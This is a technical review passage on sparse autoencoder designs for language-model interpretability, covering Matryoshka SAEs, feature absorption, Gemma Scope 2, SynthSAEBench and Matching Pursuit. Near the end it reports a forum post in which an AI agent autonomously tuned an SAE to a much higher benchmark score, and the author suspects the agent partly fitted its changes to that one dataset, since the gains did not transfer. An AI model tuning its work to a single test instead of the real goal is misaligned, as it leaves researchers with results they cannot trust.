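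This protection requires a reconstruction that includes the parent latent without the child. With fixed prefixes, every reconstruction includes either both or neither of two latents in the same group, and the last group of the Gemma SAEs holds 34,816 latents, more than half of the dictionary. Random prefixes can separate any two latents, but rarely separate neighbours. Nabeshima suspects that absorption can survive between neighbours, particularly if the parent occurs alone about as often as it occurs with the child.

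A Matryoshka SAE can also learn a child feature before its parent. A reader commenting on Nabeshima's post gave the example of a parent of size 2 on 30% of tokens and a child of size 10 on 15%. Representing the parent removes 0.3 × 2² = 1.2 of squared error and representing the child removes 0.15 × 10² = 15, so the SAE would probably learn the child first. If the child latent is in an inner group that lacks the parent latent, the nested loss even rewards absorption, because adding the parent's direction to the child latent removes 0.15 × 2² = 0.6 of squared error from that group's reconstruction.

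### Where the fidelity goes

The most direct reason Matryoshka SAEs reconstruct worse is that parent latents use up part of the L0. Nabeshima points out that an SAE with absorption can represent a parent and child feature with one active latent, while an SAE without absorption needs two. At a fixed L0, each additional active parent latent leaves one fewer for other features.

Preventing composite latents also worsens reconstruction at a given sparsity. If the first group contains a latent for "blue" and a latent for "square", both have to fire on blue squares for the inner reconstruction to be accurate. A "blue square" latent in a later group would then add little. The Matryoshka SAE therefore uses two latents where an ordinary wide SAE could use one.

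The early latents also lose some accuracy because one decoder direction has to serve several reconstructions. Suppose the parent latent fires at 1 whenever the parent is present, and training adds $\varepsilon$ times the child's direction to its decoder direction. This helps the smaller reconstructions, which have no child latent. In the full reconstruction, the child latent can supply the remaining $1-\varepsilon$ when the child is present, but when the parent occurs alone an error of $\varepsilon^2$ remains. If the child is present on a share $q$ of the parent's tokens, and the smaller reconstructions have a total weight $w$ against 1 for the full one, the loss is lowest at

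$$\varepsilon = \frac{wq}{w + 1 - q}$$

In the example, $q$ is 0.2. One smaller reconstruction gives an $\varepsilon$ of 0.11, and four give 0.17, close to the 0.2 that a narrow SAE would have by itself. With four smaller reconstructions, the extra error in the full reconstruction averages 0.24 × 0.17², or about 0.007. That is small for one child, but a general feature can have many.

### Synthetic trees and children's stories

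Bussmann and colleagues first tested the design on synthetic features arranged in a tree, where a child appeared only when its parent did. They trained an ordinary ReLU SAE and a Matryoshka SAE, each with as many latents as features. In the ordinary SAE, parent latents stopped firing when their children were present, and the decoder directions of parents and children overlapped. The Matryoshka SAE's parent latents fired regardless of which child was present, and its decoder directions matched the true features closely but not perfectly.

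The Matryoshka SAE in this test also had a control that steered its L0 to the true value of about 1.23. An SAE with gaps uses fewer latents than that, so the control would discourage absorption on its own. Nabeshima reported similar results in an earlier version of the test, but there the Matryoshka SAE recovered the true pattern on most runs, not all.

The second test used a four-layer language model trained on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories. In an SAE with 300 latents, one latent fired on "she", "her", "girl" and female names such as Lily and Sue. The closest latent in an SAE with 1,000 latents often did not fire on Lily and Sue, which had their own latents, so an accurate description would be "female words except Lily and Sue". At 25,000 latents and an L0 of 30, the closest match in Nabeshima's ordinary SAE fired only on variants of "she". The Matryoshka SAE had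 a latent whose activations correlated at 0.98 with those of the original latent, and it also had separate latents for Lily and Sue.

To check whether this was typical, Nabeshima matched every latent in the small SAEs to the most correlated latent in the large ones. At most sites in the model, Matryoshka SAEs preserved the small SAEs' latents better than ordinary SAEs did at the same L0. This is good evidence that nesting keeps general latents, but a small SAE isn't a reliable standard for what those latents should be. Feature mixing is worst in narrow SAEs, so a Matryoshka SAE could score well by reproducing the same mixed latents. Nabeshima also found that the Matryoshka SAE's weaker activations sometimes seemed harder to interpret.

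In these experiments, a Matryoshka SAE often reconstructed about as well as an ordinary SAE 0.4 times its size, so one with 25,000 latents would perform about as well as an ordinary one with 10,000.

### Results on Gemma 2 2B

In their main experiment, Bussmann and colleagues trained Matryoshka SAEs with 65,536 latents on the residual stream after layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, using 500 million tokens and L0s of 20, 40, 80, 160 and 320. They compared these SAEs with ReLU, TopK, BatchTopK, Gated, JumpReLU and p-anneal SAEs trained on the same data in the same order. The clearest comparison is with BatchTopK, because the two designs choose active latents in the same way and differ only in the nested loss.

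| Measure | Matryoshka | BatchTopK |
|---|---|---|
| Variance explained, L0 of 40 | 70% | 72% |
| First-letter absorption rate, L0 of 40 | 0.05 | 0.49 |
| Latents needed per first letter, L0 of 40 | 1 | 3 |
| Decoder variance explained by a meta-SAE, 36,864 latents | 42% | 55% |

Matryoshka SAEs explained two points less variance but reduced absorption tenfold. Their meta-SAE score (lower is better) stayed roughly constant as width increased, while that of BatchTopK SAEs rose. The most similar pairs of decoder directions were also less alike in the Matryoshka SAEs. These last two findings suggest fewer composite latents, but lower absorption would also produce both results, since a latent for "short" no longer needs to contain the direction for words that start with S.

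The Matryoshka SAEs did better than BatchTopK at every L0, and better than all six alternatives at low L0, on sparse probing for 35 concepts in professions, sentiment, language, code and news. The Matryoshka SAEs were also clearly ahead on SCR and targeted probe perturbation (TPP), although Chanin's audit casts doubt on the reliability of those two scores. Their automated interpretability scores were about the same as BatchTopK's, but a latent with gaps can score well on that test if its description mentions the gaps.

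The effect of width is the strongest argument for the design. Bussmann and colleagues compared SAEs with about 4,000, 16,000 and 65,000 latents, averaging scores over L0s of 40, 80 and 160. As width grew, nearly all of the Matryoshka SAEs' scores improved or held steady, while those of the other designs often fell. This fits the mechanism, because widening an ordinary SAE adds specific latents that can fire in place of general ones.

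Matryoshka SAEs trailed BatchTopK SAEs by less on the language model's prediction loss than on explained variance. At larger L0s, replacing the activations with Matryoshka reconstructions raised the loss about as much as replacing them with BatchTopK reconstructions. Bussmann and colleagues suggest that the nested SAEs capture more of what the model uses. This is plausible because explained variance also counts directions that have little effect on the output, but they did not identify which parts of the activation each SAE lost.

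Matryoshka SAEs showed no advantage in one test, which measured how well latents matched known features of the board in a model trained only on chess games. They performed about as well as the other designs up to an L0 of 150 and slightly worse above it. Bussmann and colleagues give this result less weight because an L0 of 150 is already large for a model with only 512 dimensions.

### How the amount of nesting changes the result

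If the nested loss causes both the gain and the higher reconstruction error, stronger nesting should increase both. Bussmann and colleagues trained several variants of the 65,536-latent SAE on 200 million tokens each, and most of the results fit this prediction.

| Change to the standard five equal levels | Fidelity | Quality of the latents |
|---|---|---|
| Three levels | Higher loss recovered | More absorption, lower SCR |
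| Ten levels | Much lower loss recovered | Slightly less absorption, much lower automated interpretability |
| Each level weighted by how many latents it adds | Prediction loss close to BatchTopK | More absorption, lower SCR |
| No gradient from larger reconstructions to earlier latents | Lower loss recovered | Less absorption at low L0, lower sparse probing and SCR |

Training with five levels was about 50% slower than training a standard SAE. Automated interpretability dropped at ten levels, so reducing absorption doesn't improve latents in every respect. The variant without gradients from larger reconstructions also scored worse on tests that don't measure fidelity, which suggests a second fault in the early latents.

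### The inner levels mix features

Nested training relies on a narrow SAE learning clean latents for general features, but narrow SAEs mix correlated features the most, and a parent feature is always correlated with its child. The first level of Bussmann and colleagues' SAE has 2,048 latents, and some later Matryoshka SAEs start with 128, well within the range where Chanin and colleagues measured the most mixing. In a forum comment on Matryoshka SAEs, Chanin reported that a narrow SAE learns distorted latents when parent and child features occur together, and that the Matryoshka SAE inherits the distortion.

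Absorption adds a negative component of the child feature to the parent latent's encoder, which keeps the latent from firing when the child is present. Mixing adds a positive component, which makes the latent fire more strongly. That probably explains why parent latents in the synthetic test had slightly larger activations when their children were present, which had puzzled Nabeshima.

Chanin and colleagues used this opposition to reduce both faults. Their balance Matryoshka SAE gives each level's loss its own weight $\beta_m$. With a weight of zero on every inner level, it is an ordinary SAE. A very large weight on the inner levels has the same effect as blocking gradients from the larger reconstructions. The inner latents then behave like a separate narrow SAE, and mixing is worst. That would explain why Bussmann and colleagues' variant without those gradients had less absorption but did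 worse at probing.

They tested the weights on four synthetic features: a parent present on 25% of inputs and three children, each present on 15% of the parent's inputs. The SAE had four latents, one of them in the inner level. With an inner weight of 0.25, the two faults nearly cancelled and the SAE recovered the features almost perfectly. They started training from the correct solution, so the experiment shows that the weighted loss hardly moves the SAE away from that solution, but not that training would find it from a random start.

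When Chanin and colleagues changed the children's frequencies to 2%, 20% and 50% of the parent's inputs, no single weight worked for all three. At the best weight, 0.17, the parent latent still mixed in some of the most frequent child and had slight gaps for the rarest. The formula for $\varepsilon$ gives a reason, since at that weight it predicts a mixing of about 0.13 for the most frequent child and 0.003 for the rarest. They suggest learning a separate weight for each latent, but have not tried it.

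For Gemma 2 2B, they trained SAEs with 32,768 latents in five nested levels, the smallest containing 128, with an L0 of 40 and ten random seeds per setting. They set each level's loss weight to a fixed multiple of the next larger level's, so a multiple of 1 gives the standard Matryoshka loss and 0 gives an ordinary BatchTopK SAE. A multiple of about 0.75, which reduces the innermost weight to 0.32 of the outermost, did better than either on TPP, sparse probing and feature splitting, and absorption stayed low. SCR instead improved with higher multiples. The researchers could not explain this difference from TPP, which is meant to measure the same thing.

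Bussmann and colleagues' weighted variant also reduced the influence of the inner levels and scored lower on SCR. Their weights roughly halve at each step inward, a larger reduction than multiplying by 0.75. Together the two studies suggest that equal weights give the inner levels somewhat too much influence for most purposes and that halving gives them too little to prevent absorption, though the studies used different widths and level sizes.

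### Distilling a stable core

Another problem is that a new training run can produce different latents. Martin-Linares and Ling (2026), in *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, try to extract general latents that remain useful when training restarts. Their procedure repeats three steps:

1. Train a Matryoshka SAE in which a small core of latents is part of every reconstruction.
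2. Score each latent in the smallest reconstruction by its activation times the gradient of the language model's prediction loss along its decoder direction. Keep the smallest set that accounts for 90% of the total score.
3. Copy only the encoder directions of that set into a new SAE, freeze them as its core, and start all the other weights afresh.

They ran seven cycles on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, with 65,536 latents, and kept the 197 latents selected in both of the last two cycles. They then trained new SAEs around this distilled core. As a control, they trained an SAE with a frozen core of random directions, which almost stopped firing during training, while the distilled core stayed active.

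The SAEs with the distilled core had less absorption than standard Matryoshka SAEs and scored better on RAVEL, but their automated interpretability scores fell sharply at the lowest L0s. In the main version, core latents did not count towards the sparsity budget, so these SAEs had more active latents than their nominal L0. A version that counted them showed similar trends.

The 197 latents suggest that some directions remain useful across restarts. They are weaker evidence that each cycle found those directions independently, because each cycle inherited and froze the encoder directions chosen by the previous one. The method could also preserve mixing, since the core comes from the smallest reconstruction, where mixing is most likely, but Martin-Linares and Ling did not measure mixing.

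### Adoption in Gemma Scope 2

In December 2025, Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope 2, a suite of SAEs for its Gemma 3 models (Google DeepMind, 2025). *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* says the team trained the SAEs with a version of the Matryoshka loss because earlier work had documented that it reduces absorption. Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope* page adds that the loss helps SAEs detect more useful concepts. The choice shows that a major laboratory considered the gain worth the loss in reconstruction, although its stated reason rests on the earlier experiments.

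McDougall and colleagues also used the ordering of the latents to choose starting points for larger models that cover several layers at once, which take much more compute to train. They took the first latents from each single-layer SAE, since nested training puts the most general ones there. Many of these represented the same concept at different layers, so the team skipped any latent that closely matched one already chosen from an earlier layer.

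Gemma Scope 2 combines the nested loss with JumpReLU and a penalty on latents that fire very often. The penalty may work against the nested loss, which makes early latents fire more often. Under the strictest setting, no latent fired on more than 10% of tokens, so no single latent could fully represent a feature present on 30% of them. Some of the most general parent features may therefore still be split across several latents or be missed on some tokens.

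### Nesting by the number of active latents

An SAE can also nest its reconstructions by the number of active latents instead of by position in the dictionary. Balagansky and colleagues did this with HierarchicalTopK, an SAE trained on its average error over every limit from 1 to 128 active latents. Researchers have used the same kind of nesting in SAEs for CLIP, a model that matches images with text.

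This form of nesting doesn't appear to reduce fidelity, since that SAE matched or beat the separately trained TopK, BatchTopK and JumpReLU SAEs. With an efficient implementation, a training step took no longer than for a standard TopK SAE. When L0 rose from 32 to 128, its automated interpretability stayed almost the same, while that of the TopK and BatchTopK SAEs dropped. It also kept more latents in use when the researchers lowered L0 after training.

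However, averaging over small budgets does not discourage absorption, and may encourage it. Suppose a token contains a parent and a child feature, both of size 1. If each has its own latent, reconstructing with one latent leaves an error of 1, and an exact reconstruction needs both. If the child latent has absorbed the parent, that latent alone reconstructs both features exactly. The same applies to a latent for a composite such as "blue square". Averaging over small budgets therefore rewards latents that combine several features, while nesting by dictionary position penalises a parent latent that fails to fire on some tokens containing the parent feature.

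Balagansky and colleagues did not test for absorption, but their data are consistent with it. HierarchicalTopK latents fired less often and more strongly than those of standard SAEs. They attribute this to pressure for the strongest latent to reconstruct well alone, but merged latents would show the same pattern. Rare, specific latents are also easy to describe, so the interpretability scores can't show whether absorption occurred.

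### Is the loss of fidelity unavoidable?

HierarchicalTopK's fidelity therefore doesn't prove that a Matryoshka SAE could avoid its own loss of fidelity, because the two designs put opposite pressure on parent latents. Nabeshima argues that any method that removes absorption will probably explain less variance at a given L0, since absorption saves active latents efficiently. This argument holds wherever features are nested. If the L0 budget is too small for every feature on a token, keeping the parent means leaving something else out.

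Part of the loss comes from the way L0 counts latents. If a token activates a "Lily" latent, anyone who knows that Lily is a female name can infer that the "female words" latent is active too. The second latent adds almost no information, but L0 counts it in full. Nabeshima suggests that a measure based on description length, the amount of information needed to record which latents fire and how strongly, would be a fairer basis for comparison. On such a measure the "female words" latent would add little, and the Matryoshka SAE might lose less or nothing.

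Another part of the extra reconstruction error seems avoidable. The mixing in early latents adds error to the full reconstruction without preserving any parent, and better weights for the levels might reduce this error. Bussmann and colleagues saw a gap in prediction loss in SAEs trained on 200 million tokens, but report that it disappeared with larger training budgets, L0s and widths. The gap in explained variance remained, and their results on Gemma are not enough to tell how much of those two points comes from keeping parent latents complete and how much from mixing.

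## Reconstruction against recovery when the true features are known

The downstream scores of Matryoshka SAEs on Gemma 2 2B don't establish whether their latents are closer to the features Gemma uses. Researchers can compare latents with the true features directly when the data are synthetic. They invent the features, generate activations from them, and train an SAE on the activations alone. However, such data rely on the same assumption as SAEs, that every feature is a fixed direction and every activation is a sum of a few such directions. If a language model stores some concepts differently, for example along a curve, these tests can't show what an SAE does with them.

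### How SynthSAEBench generates activations

Most of the toy data sets described so far had 50 features or fewer. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *SynthSAEBench*, built a standard one with 16,384 features in 768 dimensions. It generates each activation in five steps:

1. Draw one random number per feature from a normal distribution in which the numbers are slightly correlated.
2. Switch a feature on if its number exceeds a threshold. The threshold sets how often the feature occurs, from 40% of inputs for the most common feature to 0.05% for the rarest.
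3. Give each active feature a size, on average between 4 and 5.
4. Apply the hierarchy: switch off any child whose parent is off, keep at most one child per parent, and scale the child's size with its parent's.
5. Add up the directions of the active features, each multiplied by its size, plus a constant.

The hierarchy consists of 128 trees. Each has one root and three further levels with four children per parent, which makes 85 features per tree and 10,880 in total. The remaining features have no parents or children. The true L0, the average number of features active per input, is 34.

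With 16,384 directions in 768 dimensions, some overlap is unavoidable, and the average feature has a cosine similarity of about 0.15 with its closest neighbour. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso estimate that a billion features would overlap about as much in a model the size of Gemma 2 2B. The settings in step 1 imply a typical correlation of only about 0.05 between two features' random numbers, compared with 0.4 in the five-feature experiment of *Sparse but Wrong*. The hierarchy is therefore the main source of dependence between features.

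The recommended SAE has only 4,096 latents, fewer than the number of true features, because a real SAE probably also has fewer latents than its model has features. The recommended SAE can't give most features their own latent, and it can lower its squared error by mixing them into the latents it has.

### Measuring recovery

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso score an SAE on its directions and on when its latents fire.

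- **Matched cosine similarity.** An algorithm pairs latents with features one to one so that the total similarity is as high as possible. The score is the average absolute cosine similarity between each paired latent's decoder direction $w_j$ and feature direction $d_i$:

$$\frac{1}{\min(L,N)}\sum_{(i,j)\,\in\,\text{pairs}} |w_j \cdot d_i|$$

where $L$ is the number of latents and $N$ the number of features.

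- **Uniqueness.** This is the number of different features that are some latent's closest match, divided by the number of latents. If the closest matches of four latents are features A, A, B and C, uniqueness is 0.75.
- **Precision, recall and F1.** Each latent serves as a detector for its closest feature, and the scores are averages over all latents.

Uniqueness is needed because a dictionary full of duplicates could have a high F1. When researchers know the true features, they can also build a perfect SAE by hand, which Chanin uses as a reference point in his audit of SAEBench.

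### Matryoshka recovers best and reconstructs poorly

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained ReLU, JumpReLU, BatchTopK, Matryoshka and Matching Pursuit SAEs at L0s from 15 to 45, with five random seeds at each L0. Matryoshka SAEs had the highest matched cosine similarity and F1, despite poor explained variance. Matching Pursuit SAEs, which select their latents one at a time, had the highest explained variance but recovered the true features poorly. BatchTopK and JumpReLU SAEs were nearly identical in F1 at L0s of 20 and 25 and close on the other measures. The Matryoshka result matches what Karvonen and colleagues found on language models.

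The best Matryoshka SAE reached an F1 of only about 0.88. Linear probes trained with the correct labels reached 0.974 on the 4,096 most frequent features, so a linear readout can identify these features almost perfectly, but SAEs have to find them without labels. Raising L0 increased the latents' recall and lowered their precision, as in the first-letter experiments on Gemma, and no L0 brought any design close to the probes' F1.

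Matryoshka SAEs did worse at the lowest L0s because many of their latents rarely fired. AuxK trains dead latents on the full SAE's error, but the first 128 latents are also trained to reconstruct the whole activation on their own, and their error is much larger. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso therefore gave each nested level its own auxiliary loss, based on that level's error. This reduced the number of dead latents, especially at low L0, but did not eliminate them. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso believe the worse results at low L0 come from a training problem, not a flaw in the nested design. This is plausible but unproven while some latents remain dead.

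Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also changed the data to see how stable the ranking was. Stronger correlations between features raised explained variance for every design except Matryoshka and slightly lowered F1, as expected if SAEs mix correlated features. A deeper hierarchy did not change the main pattern. But when feature sizes varied widely, ReLU SAEs had the best matched cosine similarity. They have no explanation for this. The result matters because feature sizes in a language model may well vary that much.

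### How Matching Pursuit reconstructs without learning the features

Costa, Fel and colleagues (2025), in *From Flat to Hierarchical*, proposed the Matching Pursuit SAE, based on an older algorithm from signal processing. An ordinary SAE reads all its latents at once from the activation. A Matching Pursuit SAE has no separate encoder and works through the activation in steps:

1. Start with a residual $r$ equal to the activation.
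2. Project $r$ onto every decoder direction and select the latent with the largest projection.
3. Subtract that latent's contribution from $r$.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until there have been $k$ selections.

In symbols, step $t$ selects the latent $l_t$ and updates the residual:

$$l_t = \arg\max_i\, w_i \cdot r_t, \qquad r_{t+1} = r_t - (w_{l_t}\cdot r_t)\, w_{l_t}$$

Suppose that latent A has the direction (1, 0), latent B has the direction (0.6, 0.8), and the activation is (1, 0), which contains only A's feature. An encoder that takes the dot product of the activation with each decoder direction gives 1 for A and 0.6 for B. Because the directions overlap, B may fire although its feature is absent. Matching Pursuit avoids this error by selecting A first and subtracting its contribution, which leaves a residual of zero and gives B a value of zero.

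If the input also contains a feature of size 0.4 in the direction (0, 1), for which the SAE has no latent, the residual after the first selection is (0, 0.4). The projection onto latent B is 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.32, so B fires even though its feature is still absent. This lowers the squared error from 0.16 to about 0.06. Each selection lowers the squared error by the square of the projection, so selecting almost any latent that overlaps with the residual improves reconstruction.

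Chance overlap helps more when there are fewer dimensions. If the residual and all 4,096 decoder directions were random, the best latent would remove about 5% of the residual's squared length in 256 dimensions, about 2% in 768 and less than 1% in 1,536. A trained dictionary can do better than a random one.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso varied the overlap between features by changing the number of dimensions from 256 to 1,536, while keeping the number of features fixed and L0 at 25. As overlap increased, explained variance fell for every design except Matching Pursuit, for which it rose while F1 and matched cosine similarity fell. They conclude that Matching Pursuit fits the overlap between directions instead of learning the features, and suggest that this is why simple linear encoders are hard to beat. They did not trace which latents fired wrongly, but the opposite trends in reconstruction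 and recovery are strong evidence for their conclusion.

### The case for Matching Pursuit

Costa and colleagues designed the method for a structure that SynthSAEBench does not contain. Earlier research suggests that in some models, the directions of parent and child concepts are at right angles, while concepts at the same level overlap. Matching Pursuit suits this arrangement because each selection leaves a residual at right angles to the direction just subtracted, so the next selection tends to add something new, such as the child after its parent.

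The test used 20 synthetic features, of which 11 were parents and nine were children, three under each of three parents. ReLU and BatchTopK SAEs absorbed features across levels of this hierarchy. A Matryoshka SAE kept the levels apart but wrongly made the directions of siblings negatively similar. Matching Pursuit recovered both the levels and the similarity between siblings, until that similarity became too high.

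On four vision models, the Matching Pursuit SAE also explained more variance than other SAEs at equal sparsity. This is weak evidence of better latents, because on SynthSAEBench it explained more variance without recovering the true features better. Two other findings are more useful. Selecting more latents after training never increases its reconstruction error, but can increase a TopK SAE's. On models that process images and text, more of the Matching Pursuit SAE's latents responded to both.

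The 20-feature test is a better argument for the method, but it is small. In SynthSAEBench, siblings are no more alike than unrelated features, so neither data set shows how Matching Pursuit would do with many features in the geometry it was made for. On real models, the results depend on the type of data. In *Beyond SAEs*, Choi, Lim and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers on the five most informative latents. Matching Pursuit had the best scores of seven methods on both vision models. On the two language models it had the worst scores with a single latent, 0.67 on each compared with 0.70 to 0.75 for the others (0.5 is chance). Costa and colleagues say they did not intend to propose a superior design, and that Matching Pursuit may work poorly on models without such a hierarchy.

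### A harder test: 3,200 features in 100 dimensions

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, by Korznikov and colleagues, uses simpler data with far more overlap. The data has 3,200 independent features with random directions in 100 dimensions, and 20 are active on average. Every feature is equally common in one version, while frequencies in the other range from about 6% of inputs down to 0.0003%. The SAEs had 3,200 latents and a target L0 of 20, matching the data.

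When all features were equally frequent, BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the features. Only 3 of the 3,200 features had a BatchTopK latent with a cosine similarity above 0.8. TopK recovered 99.9%. When frequencies were unequal, all four designs explained about 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the features and the others recovered 7% to 9%, almost all of them among the most frequent. Matryoshka found more features of medium frequency but missed some of the most frequent ones.

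Korznikov and colleagues suggest that TopK did better because its strict limit on active features leaves training less room to find other solutions. That may be right, but the limit does not match the data, where the number of active features varies across inputs with a standard deviation of about 4.5.

Recovering 7% to 9% of the true features could also still cover much of a typical input. If the recovered features are the most frequent 8%, they make up more than half of the features active on an average input. An SAE that found only those would still be useless for anyone looking for a rare concept.

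Korznikov and colleagues argue that the correlations in real networks would only make the task harder. But the overlap between features in their data is extreme. With 20 active features in 100 dimensions, the activation's projection onto an inactive feature's direction has a standard deviation of about half a typical active feature's size. More than 50 inactive features would have projections above 1, the typical size of an active feature. An encoder that reads the activation once can't reliably tell which features are active, even with the correct directions. In SynthSAEBench, the standard deviation is only about a fifth of a feature's size.

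Korznikov and colleagues also trained the four designs on SynthSAEBench. They measured recovery by averaging the highest cosine similarities between true and learned directions, without pairing the directions one-to-one.

| Design | Explained variance, k = 20 | Recovery, k = 20 | Explained variance, k = 100 | Recovery, k = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.897 | 0.644 | 0.947 | 0.825 |
| JumpReLU | 0.844 | 0.441 | 0.889 | 0.499 |
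| BatchTopK | 0.799 | 0.322 | 0.891 | 0.489 |
| Matryoshka | 0.773 | 0.309 | 0.840 | 0.375 |

Korznikov and colleagues ranked Matryoshka last, while Chanin and Garriga-Alonso ranked it first on the same data. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso did not test TopK, so the rankings conflict only on the other three designs. The most likely cause is a difference in training. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso tuned JumpReLU for synthetic data and gave Matryoshka its own auxiliary loss, while Korznikov and colleagues reused the settings from their 100-dimensional test. However, the auxiliary loss matters most at low L0, so it probably does not explain why Matryoshka came last at 100 active latents.

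In this table, better reconstruction goes with better recovery. The designs rank in the same order on both measures at k = 20 and in almost the same order at k = 100. Explained variance can therefore help show which of several SAEs is better, but a high value doesn't guarantee recovery. BatchTopK explained 89% of the variance with a recovery score of 0.49.

### Partly random SAEs on language models

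The second half of *Sanity Checks* covers the partly random SAEs mentioned earlier, which came close to fully trained ones on several scores. Korznikov and colleagues trained three versions of each design. One had a frozen decoder, one had a frozen encoder, and one had a soft-frozen decoder, whose directions had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their random starting values.

The table shows results for BatchTopK SAEs with an L0 of 160 on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, averaged over three seeds. Where Korznikov and colleagues tried two kinds of random start, it shows the one they chose for their main comparison.

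| Version | Explained variance | Probing, one latent | Probing, five latents | RAVEL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.849 | 0.720 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.797 | 0.554 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.723 | 0.728 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.731 | 0.641 |

The main comparison uses whichever version scored best on each measure, but no single version came close to the fully trained SAEs on all of them. The frozen decoder did well at probing and badly on RAVEL, and the soft-frozen decoder did the reverse. Across designs, layers and models, fully trained SAEs did significantly better on explained variance in all 30 comparisons, on one-latent probing in 21 and on RAVEL in 20.

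The soft-frozen decoder is also less random than its name suggests. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that the chance of any latent starting close enough to a given feature to align with it is below $10^{-315}$. But training can move a latent to a cosine similarity of 0.6 with a feature orthogonal to its starting direction while keeping a similarity of 0.8 with that direction, since $0.8^2 + 0.6^2 = 1$. For comparison, two unrelated directions in Gemma have a similarity of about 0.02. When Korznikov and colleagues tightened the limit to 0.95, which still allows a similarity of about 0.31 with such a feature, explained variance fell to 0.691, probing to 0.637 and RAVEL to 0.681.

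The encoder is trained in both the frozen-decoder and soft-frozen versions. This helps explain why the soft-frozen SAE nearly matched the fully trained one on automated interpretability, where the score depends only on when latents fire. When the encoder was frozen, only about 30% of latents scored above 0.7.

The baselines still cast serious doubt on the scores. Among 73,728 latents, some will track a concept such as sentiment by chance, and the frozen encoder's probing accuracy of 0.64 gives a rough idea of the size of this effect. At layer 19, RAVEL scores ranged only from 0.491 to 0.512 across all the BatchTopK versions, so the test hardly distinguished trained directions from random ones. TopK's success on synthetic data did not carry over to Gemma, where its partly random versions were about as competitive with the trained SAE as those of the other designs.

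### Classical sparse coding

An SAE's encoder has to guess the active latents in one pass. Classical sparse coding instead solves a small optimisation problem for each input. Choi and colleagues built this into a method called ConSDL, which replaces the encoder with a search for the activations $a$ that minimise

$$\tfrac12\,\|x - W_{\text{dec}}\,a - b_{\text{dec}}\|_2^2 + \lambda \|a\|_1, \qquad a \ge 0$$

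The L1 penalty causes shrinkage, as it does in a ReLU SAE, so ConSDL re-estimates the strengths of the selected latents without the penalty before updating the dictionary. An extra term discourages latents that fire on the same input from having similar directions, because otherwise thousands of latents become duplicates.

ConSDL and six SAE designs were compared on 16 synthetic data sets in 768 dimensions, with 3,072 to 12,288 features and about 60 active per input. ConSDL recovered the feature directions and activations almost perfectly in all 16. The SAEs did well when the features were few and similar in frequency, but got worse as the number of features grew or their frequencies became more unequal.

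To separate encoder faults from dictionary faults, Choi and colleagues kept the decoders of trained SAEs fixed and optimised the activations for each input. The table shows the correlation between true and learned activations before and after this optimisation, when all features are equally frequent.

| Design | Features | Matched cosine similarity | Correlation, encoder | Correlation, optimised |
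|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | about 3,000 | 0.983 | 0.833 | 0.975 |
| ReLU | about 9,000 | 0.777 | 0.555 | 0.672 |
| ReLU | about 12,000 | 0.367 | 0.157 | 0.168 |
| TopK | about 3,000 | 0.982 | 0.862 | 0.947 |
| TopK | about 9,000 | 0.227 | 0.048 | 0.048 |
| TopK | about 12,000 | 0.181 | 0.023 | 0.023 |

When the directions are right, most of the error comes from the one-pass encoder, and optimising the activations removes it. Better activations barely help if the directions are wrong. TopK, which clearly did best in *Sanity Checks*, fails here well before ReLU does. Limited training may explain some of these failures, because each SAE saw one million activations five times, compared with 200 million in SynthSAEBench. ConSDL had the same data, so it at least needs fewer examples.

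A more powerful search for active latents helps here but hurts Matching Pursuit, and two differences may explain why. ConSDL's penalty rejects a latent that barely lowers the error, while Matching Pursuit always selects its full quota of latents. The SAEs in this test also seem to have had as many latents as there were features, which would leave less error for a latent to fit by chance. Choi and colleagues did not test ConSDL on data with far more features than latents, the setting in which Matching Pursuit failed.

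Choi and colleagues also measured whether training runs on real models with different random seeds produced the same latents. Averaged over two vision and two language models, ConSDL's decoder directions had a similarity of 0.84 across seeds and its activations a correlation of 0.78. These are 17.6% and 35.9% above the average of the six SAE designs, but only 1.9% and 13.3% above the best design on each measure. On the synthetic data, consistency correlated with recovery at 0.90 for directions and 0.99 for activations. Consistency is weaker evidence of recovery on a real model, where a method could make the same mistake on every run. ConSDL did no better than the best SAEs at probing the language models. They tested only small models, and ConSDL takes more compute to train than an SAE.

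### What carries over to language models

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso describe SynthSAEBench as a lower bound, since a design that fails when the features really are linear directions is unlikely to work on a language model. This argument holds only if the synthetic data are no harder than real activations in other respects. They calculate that even ten trillion features would overlap less in a model with 6,000 dimensions than the features in SynthSAEBench do, so a design that fails because of overlap might do better on a large model. Rankings also reverse between studies, with TopK first in one and far behind in another, which suggests that a ranking from one synthetic data set depends heavily on that data set's settings.

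Good results on synthetic data do not guarantee good results on language models either. *Letting Claude Do Autonomous Research to Improve SAEs*, a March 2026 forum post by one of the benchmark's creators, describes how an AI agent modified a Matryoshka SAE until its F1 on SynthSAEBench rose from 0.88 to 0.97, matching the supervised probes. Matched cosine similarity rose from 0.78 to 0.84. One change lets the encoder refine its estimate over a few steps. Using more than three steps raised explained variance but worsened recovery, as with Matching Pursuit. On language models, the setting that had worked best on synthetic data seemed to break the SAE, and with a gentler setting the author could not distinguish any gain from noise. He suspects that the agent partly fitted its changes to this one data set.

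The same author also measured how good the directions could be if the encoder made no mistakes. He trained a decoder with 4,096 latents directly on the true activations, and its matched cosine similarity was about 0.87. At that similarity, roughly a quarter of a direction's squared length does not lie along the true feature. This error comes from minimising squared error with fewer latents than features, so a better encoder can't remove it. He doubts that anything but a new reconstruction loss could.

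## Architecture rankings on language models, and how far the scores can be trusted

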